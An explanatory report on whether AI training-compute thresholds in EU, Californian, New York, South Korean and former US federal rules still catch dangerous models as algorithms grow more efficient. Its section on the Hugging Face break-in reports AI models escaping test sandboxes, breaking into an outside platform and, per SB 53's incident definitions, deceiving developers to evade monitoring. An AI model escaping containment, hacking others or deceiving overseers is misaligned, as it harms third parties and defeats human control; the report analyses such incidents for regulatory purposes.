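# Would Training-Compute Thresholds Still Work If Dangerous AI Needed Far Less Compute?

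## What are training-compute thresholds, and which laws use them?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or regulation. A developer that uses more than that number to train an AI model takes on extra duties, which may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's is 10^26. New York and South Korea also have thresholds, and the United States federal government had one for a little under fifteen months.

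Lawmakers worry that a model could evade its developer's control, break into computer networks without supervision, or help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can test for those abilities before a model exists, and testing a finished model is slow and open to dispute. Counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model is easier, and for more than a decade the models that took the most arithmetic have tended to be the most capable. Lawmakers therefore use the count as a proxy for danger, but this can produce *missed models*, which are dangerous but fall below the threshold, and *needlessly caught models*, which are harmless but fall above it.

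### What the number counts

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with the user's input. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model's output is good. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, is the car's speed.

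Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, and picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning along the way. Developers then refine it by *fine-tuning* on smaller, more carefully chosen data and by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. A *training run* is one such session on a set of chips. Using the trained model to produce answers is called *inference*, and it takes compute too. One answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service produces so many answers that their total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. The European and Californian thresholds don't count the compute used to answer users.

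The arithmetic of a training run is simple enough to do on paper:

training compute = number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example with a single chip. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That figure assumes the chip always runs at its rated speed. In real training runs, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, which is why the formula includes the word "useful". Nvidia's H100, which this report uses to convert FLOP into hardware, is rated at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second but delivers about 4 × 10^14 in training.

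Together, 10,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second, so they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The laws also use 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. In the same 29 days, 100 H100s could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP, and 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26. With only 10,000 H100s, the 10^26 run would take more than nine months.

There is less agreement about which computation counts toward the total than the formula suggests. Estimates of training compute customarily cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out the trial runs before it and the refinement after it. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators also count only pretraining. They argue that re-counting after each round of fine-tuning would be impractical, because developers fine-tune a model many times, often at other companies, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about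 1% to the pretraining total (14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model). The EU's recitals, however, include pretraining, fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data, and California includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Heim and Koessler also report that refinements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. This is a problem for both approaches, because even a total that includes refinement could rise by only 1% while the model improves as much as it would with five times the training compute.

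That is one instance of *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute buys. It rises as researchers find better training methods, model designs and data. To compare models from different years, researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency gained since some base year and call the product *effective compute*. If developers can now reach the same capability with a quarter of the FLOP they needed in the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25, but it still counts as 10^25 under the law.

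### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the most systematic case for the thresholds. They start from *scaling laws*, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, the size of its prediction errors. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, and lower loss tends to bring new abilities. These abilities bring risk in two ways. Many skills, such as automated hacking, are useful to attackers as well as defenders. People also use a capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more harm.

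The step from compute to loss is the most reliable in that chain, and the step from loss to any particular ability is much less so. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or subtract, but at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, performance on arithmetic jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement until the answers are exactly right. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reasonably replies that real-world outcomes are often all-or-nothing too. A self-driving car, for example, either crashes or it doesn't. Either way, a lawmaker cannot expect any FLOP number to mark the point where a given danger begins.

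The remaining reasons are practical, and they probably did more than the scaling laws to bring compute into legislation.

The main advantage of compute thresholds is that they can be applied before training starts. A developer knows how many chips it has booked and for how long, so it can calculate the total compute, and a regulator can hear about a model months before it exists. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it is at least partly trained, or count its users until it is on sale.

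Outsiders can also check a developer's compute total. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the code or the data. Developers also can't easily evade a threshold by cutting compute, because with a given model design and training method, using less compute means accepting a weaker model. Heim and Koessler separate this kind of evasion from the slow improvement of algorithms, which lowers the compute needed for everyone and which they do not regard as circumvention. That distinction is fair to developers, but a regulator misses the model in both cases.

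The cost of compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount used, so a high threshold applies to companies that can afford compliance staff and spares universities, start-ups and individual researchers.

Only some of these reasons depend on dangerous training being expensive. Developers could count FLOP in advance just as easily if dangerous models took a thousandth of today's compute. But thresholds spare small developers only while dangerous training is expensive. If it took a hundred chips and a month, a threshold low enough to catch the dangerous run would also catch many university laboratories. Checking through cloud companies would also be harder, because a hundred-chip customer looks much like any other.

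Heim and Koessler call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and a still cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They acknowledge that direct estimates of risk, tests of what a model can do and effective compute all track danger more closely than raw FLOP does. But each is much harder to measure, and they argue that a first check has to be cheap and early. They therefore propose using the threshold as an "initial filter". Crossing it should give the regulator information about the model and oblige the developer to spend money on understanding its risks. Evaluations should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would let regulators impose precautionary safeguards based on the FLOP count alone, provided that they can lift them later if the model turns out to be harmless.

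A model below the threshold has therefore not passed any test. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and they leave part of that problem to other laws. Their paper is partly an answer to the researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is imperfect and may weaken, but they expect it to weaken gradually, which would leave regulators time to adjust. If it failed suddenly instead, the threshold would keep letting dangerous models through while people still trusted it.

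### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The table sets out the main rules that use, or used, a compute threshold.

| Rule | Number | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, images or video | Probable status as a general-purpose model: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 |
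| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notification within two weeks, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; the 2026 amendments left the number alone |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
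| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute | Binding safety duties on the developer | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework and risk assessments | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
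| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, in the text that the legislature passed in 2025 | Safety protocols and incident reports | Enacted |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and mitigation, monitoring of safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |

California's threshold of 10^26 is ten times Europe's 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimate that the training compute of leading models grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes around twenty months.

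### Europe's presumption

The lower of the two European thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, comes from European Commission guidelines rather than the AI Act itself. The guidelines address what counts as a *general-purpose AI model*, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large data set, and the leading companies' models are far larger. The criterion is only indicative, so a narrow model above 10^23 FLOP can fail to qualify and a versatile one below it can still qualify. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively,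 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open licence is exempt from some of these requirements.

It loses that exemption at 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text as of 27 July 2026, creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The class covers models with "high impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

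Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so notification can come while the model is still in training. The provider may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the FLOP count. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day the provider hears the decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties run from the moment the model crossed the threshold. Those duties are to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft and tampering.

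A model that the threshold catches needlessly can be removed from the European class. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons.

Article 51 also covers more models than most summaries suggest. Its legal condition is high-impact capability, which benchmarks and other technical tools can establish, and the FLOP count only creates a presumption. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission when a model meets that condition, so on a plain reading a provider that reaches the frontier with 10^24 FLOP already has to come forward. The Commission's FAQ, however, describes only two routes into the class, the compute threshold and the Commission's own designation.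 A provider relying on the FAQ could reasonably conclude that below 10^25 FLOP it can wait for the Commission to act. Developers above the threshold count their own compute and report themselves, but below it an official or a scientist on the panel first has to notice that the model exists and suspect that it is dangerous.

The EU revised the AI Act in the summer of 2026, mostly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the annex of designation criteria, so the 10^25 presumption remains as the legislature wrote it in 2024. Recital 111, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, describes an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient.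 Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### The American order, and South Korea's decree

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the first compute threshold any government put into effect. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was close to Heim and Koessler's filter, since it triggered reporting requirements and left the decision about safeguards for later.

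The order set two other thresholds. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Reaching it would take about 100 H100s running for a month, compared with 100,000 for the general threshold. The drafters evidently thought that a narrow model could be dangerous with that much less compute. The order also required anyone with a computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second to report it, whatever they planned to use it for. That is about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed, and at realistic efficiency such a cluster would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

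President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. South Korea has since adopted the order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It set the number by decree under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout their models' lives and keep a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

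### California's veto and what followed

California came close to adopting a compute threshold with much greater legal consequences. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have attached binding safety duties to "covered models." According to an analysis for the California Assembly, these were models trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations or more would have produced another covered model.

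SB 1047 would have covered only developers whose training runs exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, so falling chip prices would have shrunk the law's reach at any given amount of compute. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, so it costs over $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than about $1.44 an hour. As chips get cheaper, more developers exceed a fixed FLOP threshold, but the same runs can fall below a fixed dollar threshold.

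The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have held large models to strict standards even for their most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using them in a risky setting. At the end of the message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis of a later bill, he called for rules based on evidence and wrote that "any framework for effectively regulating AI needs to keep pace with the technology itself."

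Newsom was making a forecast. His message did not name a small specialised model that had proved more dangerous than the large ones, and in 2024 the general-purpose models raising the most alarm were also among the largest. A defender of thresholds could also answer that a filter that misses some dangerous models is better than no filter, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof of safety. This defence is weaker for SB 1047 than for a reporting rule, because the more legal duties depend on one number, the more people will assume that models below it are safe.

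After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how he rebuilt a narrower bill, SB 53, around those recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

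California's SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold. It defines a frontier model as a *foundation model* trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU counts only floating-point operations, which nearly all training now uses, but California's wording would also cover training on hardware that used integer operations. The dollar test now applies to the company instead of the model. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

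A start-up with $50 million in revenue that crossed the 10^26 threshold would have to publish a short report with each new model, covering its intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions. It would have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. It also could not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for assessing these risks, summarise its assessment results when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

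These duties are lighter than those of SB 1047, which weakens half of Newsom's complaint. If the law covers a model needlessly, the developer now has only some paperwork to do. The other half, that a threshold can miss specialised models, still stands, and SB 53's wording strengthens it. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model built only to design proteins meets none of these conditions, so the law doesn't cover it, however much compute it used. Europe's systemic-risk class has the same gap because it too covers only general-purpose models. Of the thresholds in the table, only the revoked federal order's 10^23 line was meant for specialised models.

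SB 53 also doesn't cover small general models. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be needed. For now, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold. State officials can't designate individual models as the Commission can, so they can't bring a particular model trained with 10^25 operations under the law. A developer above 10^26 also can't obtain an exemption by arguing its case.

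By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the statute's definitions. It must consider how early, how simply and how verifiably a person could tell whether the law applies. These are almost exactly the reasons Heim and Koessler give for using compute, so the criteria tilt the review toward compute.

New York and Illinois have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the three states' laws as measures based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of more than $100 million in compute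 costs, as SB 1047 had. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks. It also lists which companies the law should cover among the decisions California still has to get right.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Two months later, his office published recommendations that go well beyond SB 53, summarized in a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are proposals,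 and SB 53's definitions remain the law. But the release describes the baseline standards as ones that "all AI companies must follow", which, read literally, includes no FLOP threshold.

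## Do the thresholds catch the most capable models of 2026?

Outsiders can rarely tell which models exceed these thresholds, because AI companies keep their training compute secret from competitors. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety side of the company's scaling, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute Claude needs. He acknowledged that publishing this would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject too important to keep secret.

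California and South Korea both set their thresholds at 10^26. If McCandlish's figure is right, some of the strongest models of 2026 fell below both.

### What the disclosure leaves open

McCandlish gave no total for any single model and did not list the models below the threshold. The word "most" is of little use to a regulator by itself, because a company that sells a range of models releases many small, cheap ones that nobody expected to need 10^26 FLOP. It is more informative that frontier models were also below the threshold.

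He also did not publish how he counted. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. California counts that training too, so the models do not fall below the threshold because Anthropic left out the later stages.

Other counting choices could still change the total. Developers often keep training an existing model and release the result under a new version number, and SB 53 adds these rounds together. If a first version takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer then trains it further, twice, with 2 × 10^25 each time, the third version has a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law covers it, although no single round reached the threshold. McCandlish did not say whether his totals add up rounds in this way, or whether they include the compute used to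 generate synthetic training data, which the EU's recitals count.

Chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits, and SB 53 counts an operation the same either way. But 8-bit operations run about twice as fast on older chips and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Vladimir Nesov, who replied in backslashN's thread. Anyone estimating a model's FLOP from the number of chips and the length of the run therefore needs to know which format the developer used.

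### Are the largest models still above 10^26?

Nesov, who has published his own estimates of the compute behind many frontier models, points out that McCandlish's disclosure covers only "most" models released in 2026, so the biggest may have used more. He thinks Anthropic's most powerful model, released under the names Fable and Mythos, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5, the latest in a smaller line, probably did too. His candidates for the models below the threshold are Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

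All of these are guesses, and the disclosure had just forced him to revise one. He had estimated that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, working partly from what the company charges for them and what they probably cost to run. A common rule of thumb shows where the number comes from. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each *token*, a word or fragment of a word in the training text. In models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, only the active ones count:

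training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Nesov previously assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 7.8 × 10^13 tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 25,000 H100s could complete that training in about twelve weeks.

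Neither set of assumptions is unreasonable, yet the results differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold. A regulator without records from the developer or its cloud provider would face the same uncertainty. One of the main arguments for compute thresholds is that outsiders can check a model's total, but they can't do so with only the finished model and its price list; they need those records.

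If Nesov is right about Fable, California's threshold still catches the most powerful model Anthropic sells. He also expects the company's large pretraining run, postponed to January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the threshold. A defender of SB 53 could reasonably argue that a law aimed at extreme risks should focus on the top model and leave out the next tier.

This defence is hard to square with McCandlish's statement that some models below 10^26 advanced the frontier, which means that at least on some tasks they could do what no earlier model could. For Nesov, the crux is how much compute it takes before the more dangerous abilities appear. If they appear only in models like Fable, missing Opus matters little. Supposing that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, he estimates that training methods developed since then would reduce the compute needed for an equally capable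 model to about 10^26. SB 53 covers only models that use *more* than 10^26, so even in this favourable case, a repeat of Fable 5.0 would be right at the threshold.

### Does one large model bring the rest under the rules?

The threshold also has a more practical defence. A company with one model above 10^26 FLOP has to write a safety framework, assign people to it and set up a way of reporting incidents, and it might well apply the same procedures to everything it builds. If so, it would hardly matter that a particular Opus model used only 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

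The framework that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish "applies to the developer's frontier models", according to a California Assembly analysis. The developer must also publish a transparency report, but only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Since the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic could comply fully for Fable without having to publish either document for a model below that threshold released the same week.

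McCandlish's comments support this reading. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers' models. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and more of its models would come under the rules. If one model above the threshold already brought all of a company's models under the rules, the change would make no difference to Anthropic.

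Developers may still choose to extend their frameworks to smaller models, partly because doing so takes little work. According to the California Assembly analysis, the law sets no standards for the content of these frameworks and asks developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a company can drop a voluntary practice without telling anyone, and the state cannot penalize it for doing so. And a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 is not a frontier developer, however capable those models are and however much money the company makes, so it has no framework to extend.

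### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment where developers run risky tests. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident even though California's law did not require it to. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models.

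These disclosures are some evidence that large companies will report incidents the law does not cover. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because the Hugging Face break-in had an outside victim who might have discovered it, and nobody knows how many incidents companies kept to themselves.

People disagree about why the law did not apply. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. He also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so he was not speaking from first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's models. If he is right, the models did not legally count as frontier models, and OpenAI was only "encouraged" to report.

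OpenAI explains the gap without reference to FLOP. The company opposed SB 53 before it passed, but on 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen it. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It means a narrow set of incidents, those involving "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

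The text of SB 53 suggests that OpenAI has found a real gap. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident the statute lists, three involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody could fit only the fourth kind, and only if it also deceived its developer. OpenAI might therefore have owed California no report even if its models had been trained with 10^27 FLOP.

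Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic proposes, would not by itself have made the break-in reportable. OpenAI's amendment concerns "frontier models", and as long as that term means models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have no duty to report a similar break-in by a smaller model. California would need both changes to be sure of hearing about the next such break-in.

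Newsom's advisers proposed broader measures, including wider incident reporting and containment plans, checked by someone other than the developer, that would let a company shut its models down. The Governor of California's announcement of the proposals cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The governor convened the advisers after a series of high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and companies, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

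Wider reporting would address the definition of an incident, and independent testing during training would cover models before release. Whether the new rules would also cover models below 10^26 depends on how the legislature defines the companies and models subject to them. The legislature may take this up soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with legislators from January 2027 to put the recommendations into effect.

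### The opposite problem in Europe

When SB 53 passed, lawyers worried that it would eventually cover too many models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, warned of "scope creep" as cheaper computing and heavy investment pushed more models over 10^26. Another firm's guide, Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, quotes a forecast that the number of models above that threshold would nearly double every year, from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030.

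The firm gives no margin of error, and the disclosure is a reason to want a wide one. The forecast has to rely on outsiders' estimates wherever developers keep their totals secret. If the estimates for efficient developers are four times too high, as Nesov's was, every model of theirs that analysts place between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 is actually below the threshold. The forecast may still be right that the number of large models will rise, since companies keep building larger clusters. But it counts models by training compute, and some of the best could fall below the threshold even as that number rises.

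Europe's lower threshold is less likely to miss capable models but more likely to catch models needlessly. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the number, which reflects the technology of 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. At chip prices that make a 10^26 FLOP run cost $100 million, a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $10 million, which many companies far from the frontier can afford.

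The table applies the two thresholds to four models. The training totals for the Claude models are Nesov's guesses, and the other total is an illustration.

| Model | Training compute | EU, 10^25 FLOP | California and South Korea, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Opus 4 model | about 7 × 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered |
| Fable 5.0 | about 3 × 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Covered |
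| A repeat of Fable 5.0 with newer training methods | about 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | On the threshold |
| An ordinary model from a company well behind the frontier | 2 × 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered |

The EU's threshold covers both the ordinary model and Fable, while California's covers neither the ordinary model nor an Opus model. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover the Opus models, but it would also cover the ordinary ones unless the lower threshold applied only to large developers. Even then, it would needlessly cover a rich company well behind the frontier.

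How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires of the models it covers. The EU attaches its heavier duties to the lower threshold, and a provider that wants an unremarkable model exempted has to persuade the Commission. Across tens of models, this creates a lot of work for providers and the Commission over models that few people consider dangerous.

In California, missing a strong model is the more serious error, because the state loses information. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, so that later policy rests on more than speculation. If some frontier models fall below 10^26 FLOP, the state gets a disproportionate share of its evidence from developers that use a lot of compute, and learns least about those that use compute most efficiently.

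The California Department of Technology's first yearly review of SB 53's definitions, due by 1 January 2027, is the obvious chance to fix this. The statute directs the department to recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models at the frontier of AI development, and by McCandlish's account the current one leaves some of them out. But the department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, about eight weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute its models had used.

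## How fast do better algorithms outdate a fixed threshold, and can lawmakers keep up?

A fixed threshold goes out of date because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. If another developer could later build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the law would not cover it. How soon that happens depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

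### Calculating the drift

Let C be the compute that some fixed capability needs today, T the legal threshold, and g the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. After t years, a developer needs C / g^t. The capability slips under the threshold when that amount equals T, which gives

t = log(C/T) / log(g)

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the threshold is 10^25, the ratio C/T is 10. The compute needed falls to the threshold in 2.1 years at g = 3, one year at g = 10, and about seven months at g = 60. The table adds two larger models, using Vladimir Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the training compute of Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and his estimate of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

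| Compute needed today | Threshold | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 2.5 years | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 4.6 years | 2.2 years | 15 months |

Because the time depends on the logarithm of the ratio, every tenfold cut in a threshold adds the same delay. Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would keep a given capability covered for an extra 2.1 years if g is 3, or an extra seven months if g is 60. Lowering it to 10^24 would add the same time again, and would also cover many more harmless models.

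The formula assumes that g stays constant and is the same for small and large models. Research on g shows that neither assumption is reliable.

### Why estimates of g run from 3 to 60

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the range of published estimates at 3 to 60 a year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that favours stopping the development of more advanced AI. He takes the range from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, a 2026 analysis by Ho, and a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher.

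To measure g, researchers compare the training compute of models from different years that perform equally well. Much of the spread in estimates comes from differences in how they judge equal performance and which models they compare.

The low end comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, all on two standard collections of text, and compared how well each model predicted the text with how much compute its training took. They then fitted a scaling law with an extra term that let each FLOP count for more over time. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so g ≈ 2.8. The margin of error was five to fourteen months, so g could have been anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. The data end in 2023, before most of today's methods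 for refining a model after pretraining came into use.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned what that average means in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The earlier work implied that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed the period's main innovations one at a time from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the *transformer*, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so small experiments hardly show it.

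This finding limits how far one can extrapolate the drift formula. If many efficiency gains appear only in large runs, the compute needed for a given capability may fall from today's 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 at roughly the estimated rate, but the next drops, to 10^24 and then 10^23, could take longer. The finding is only slightly reassuring about dangerous low-compute AI, because the next innovation might work best at small scale.

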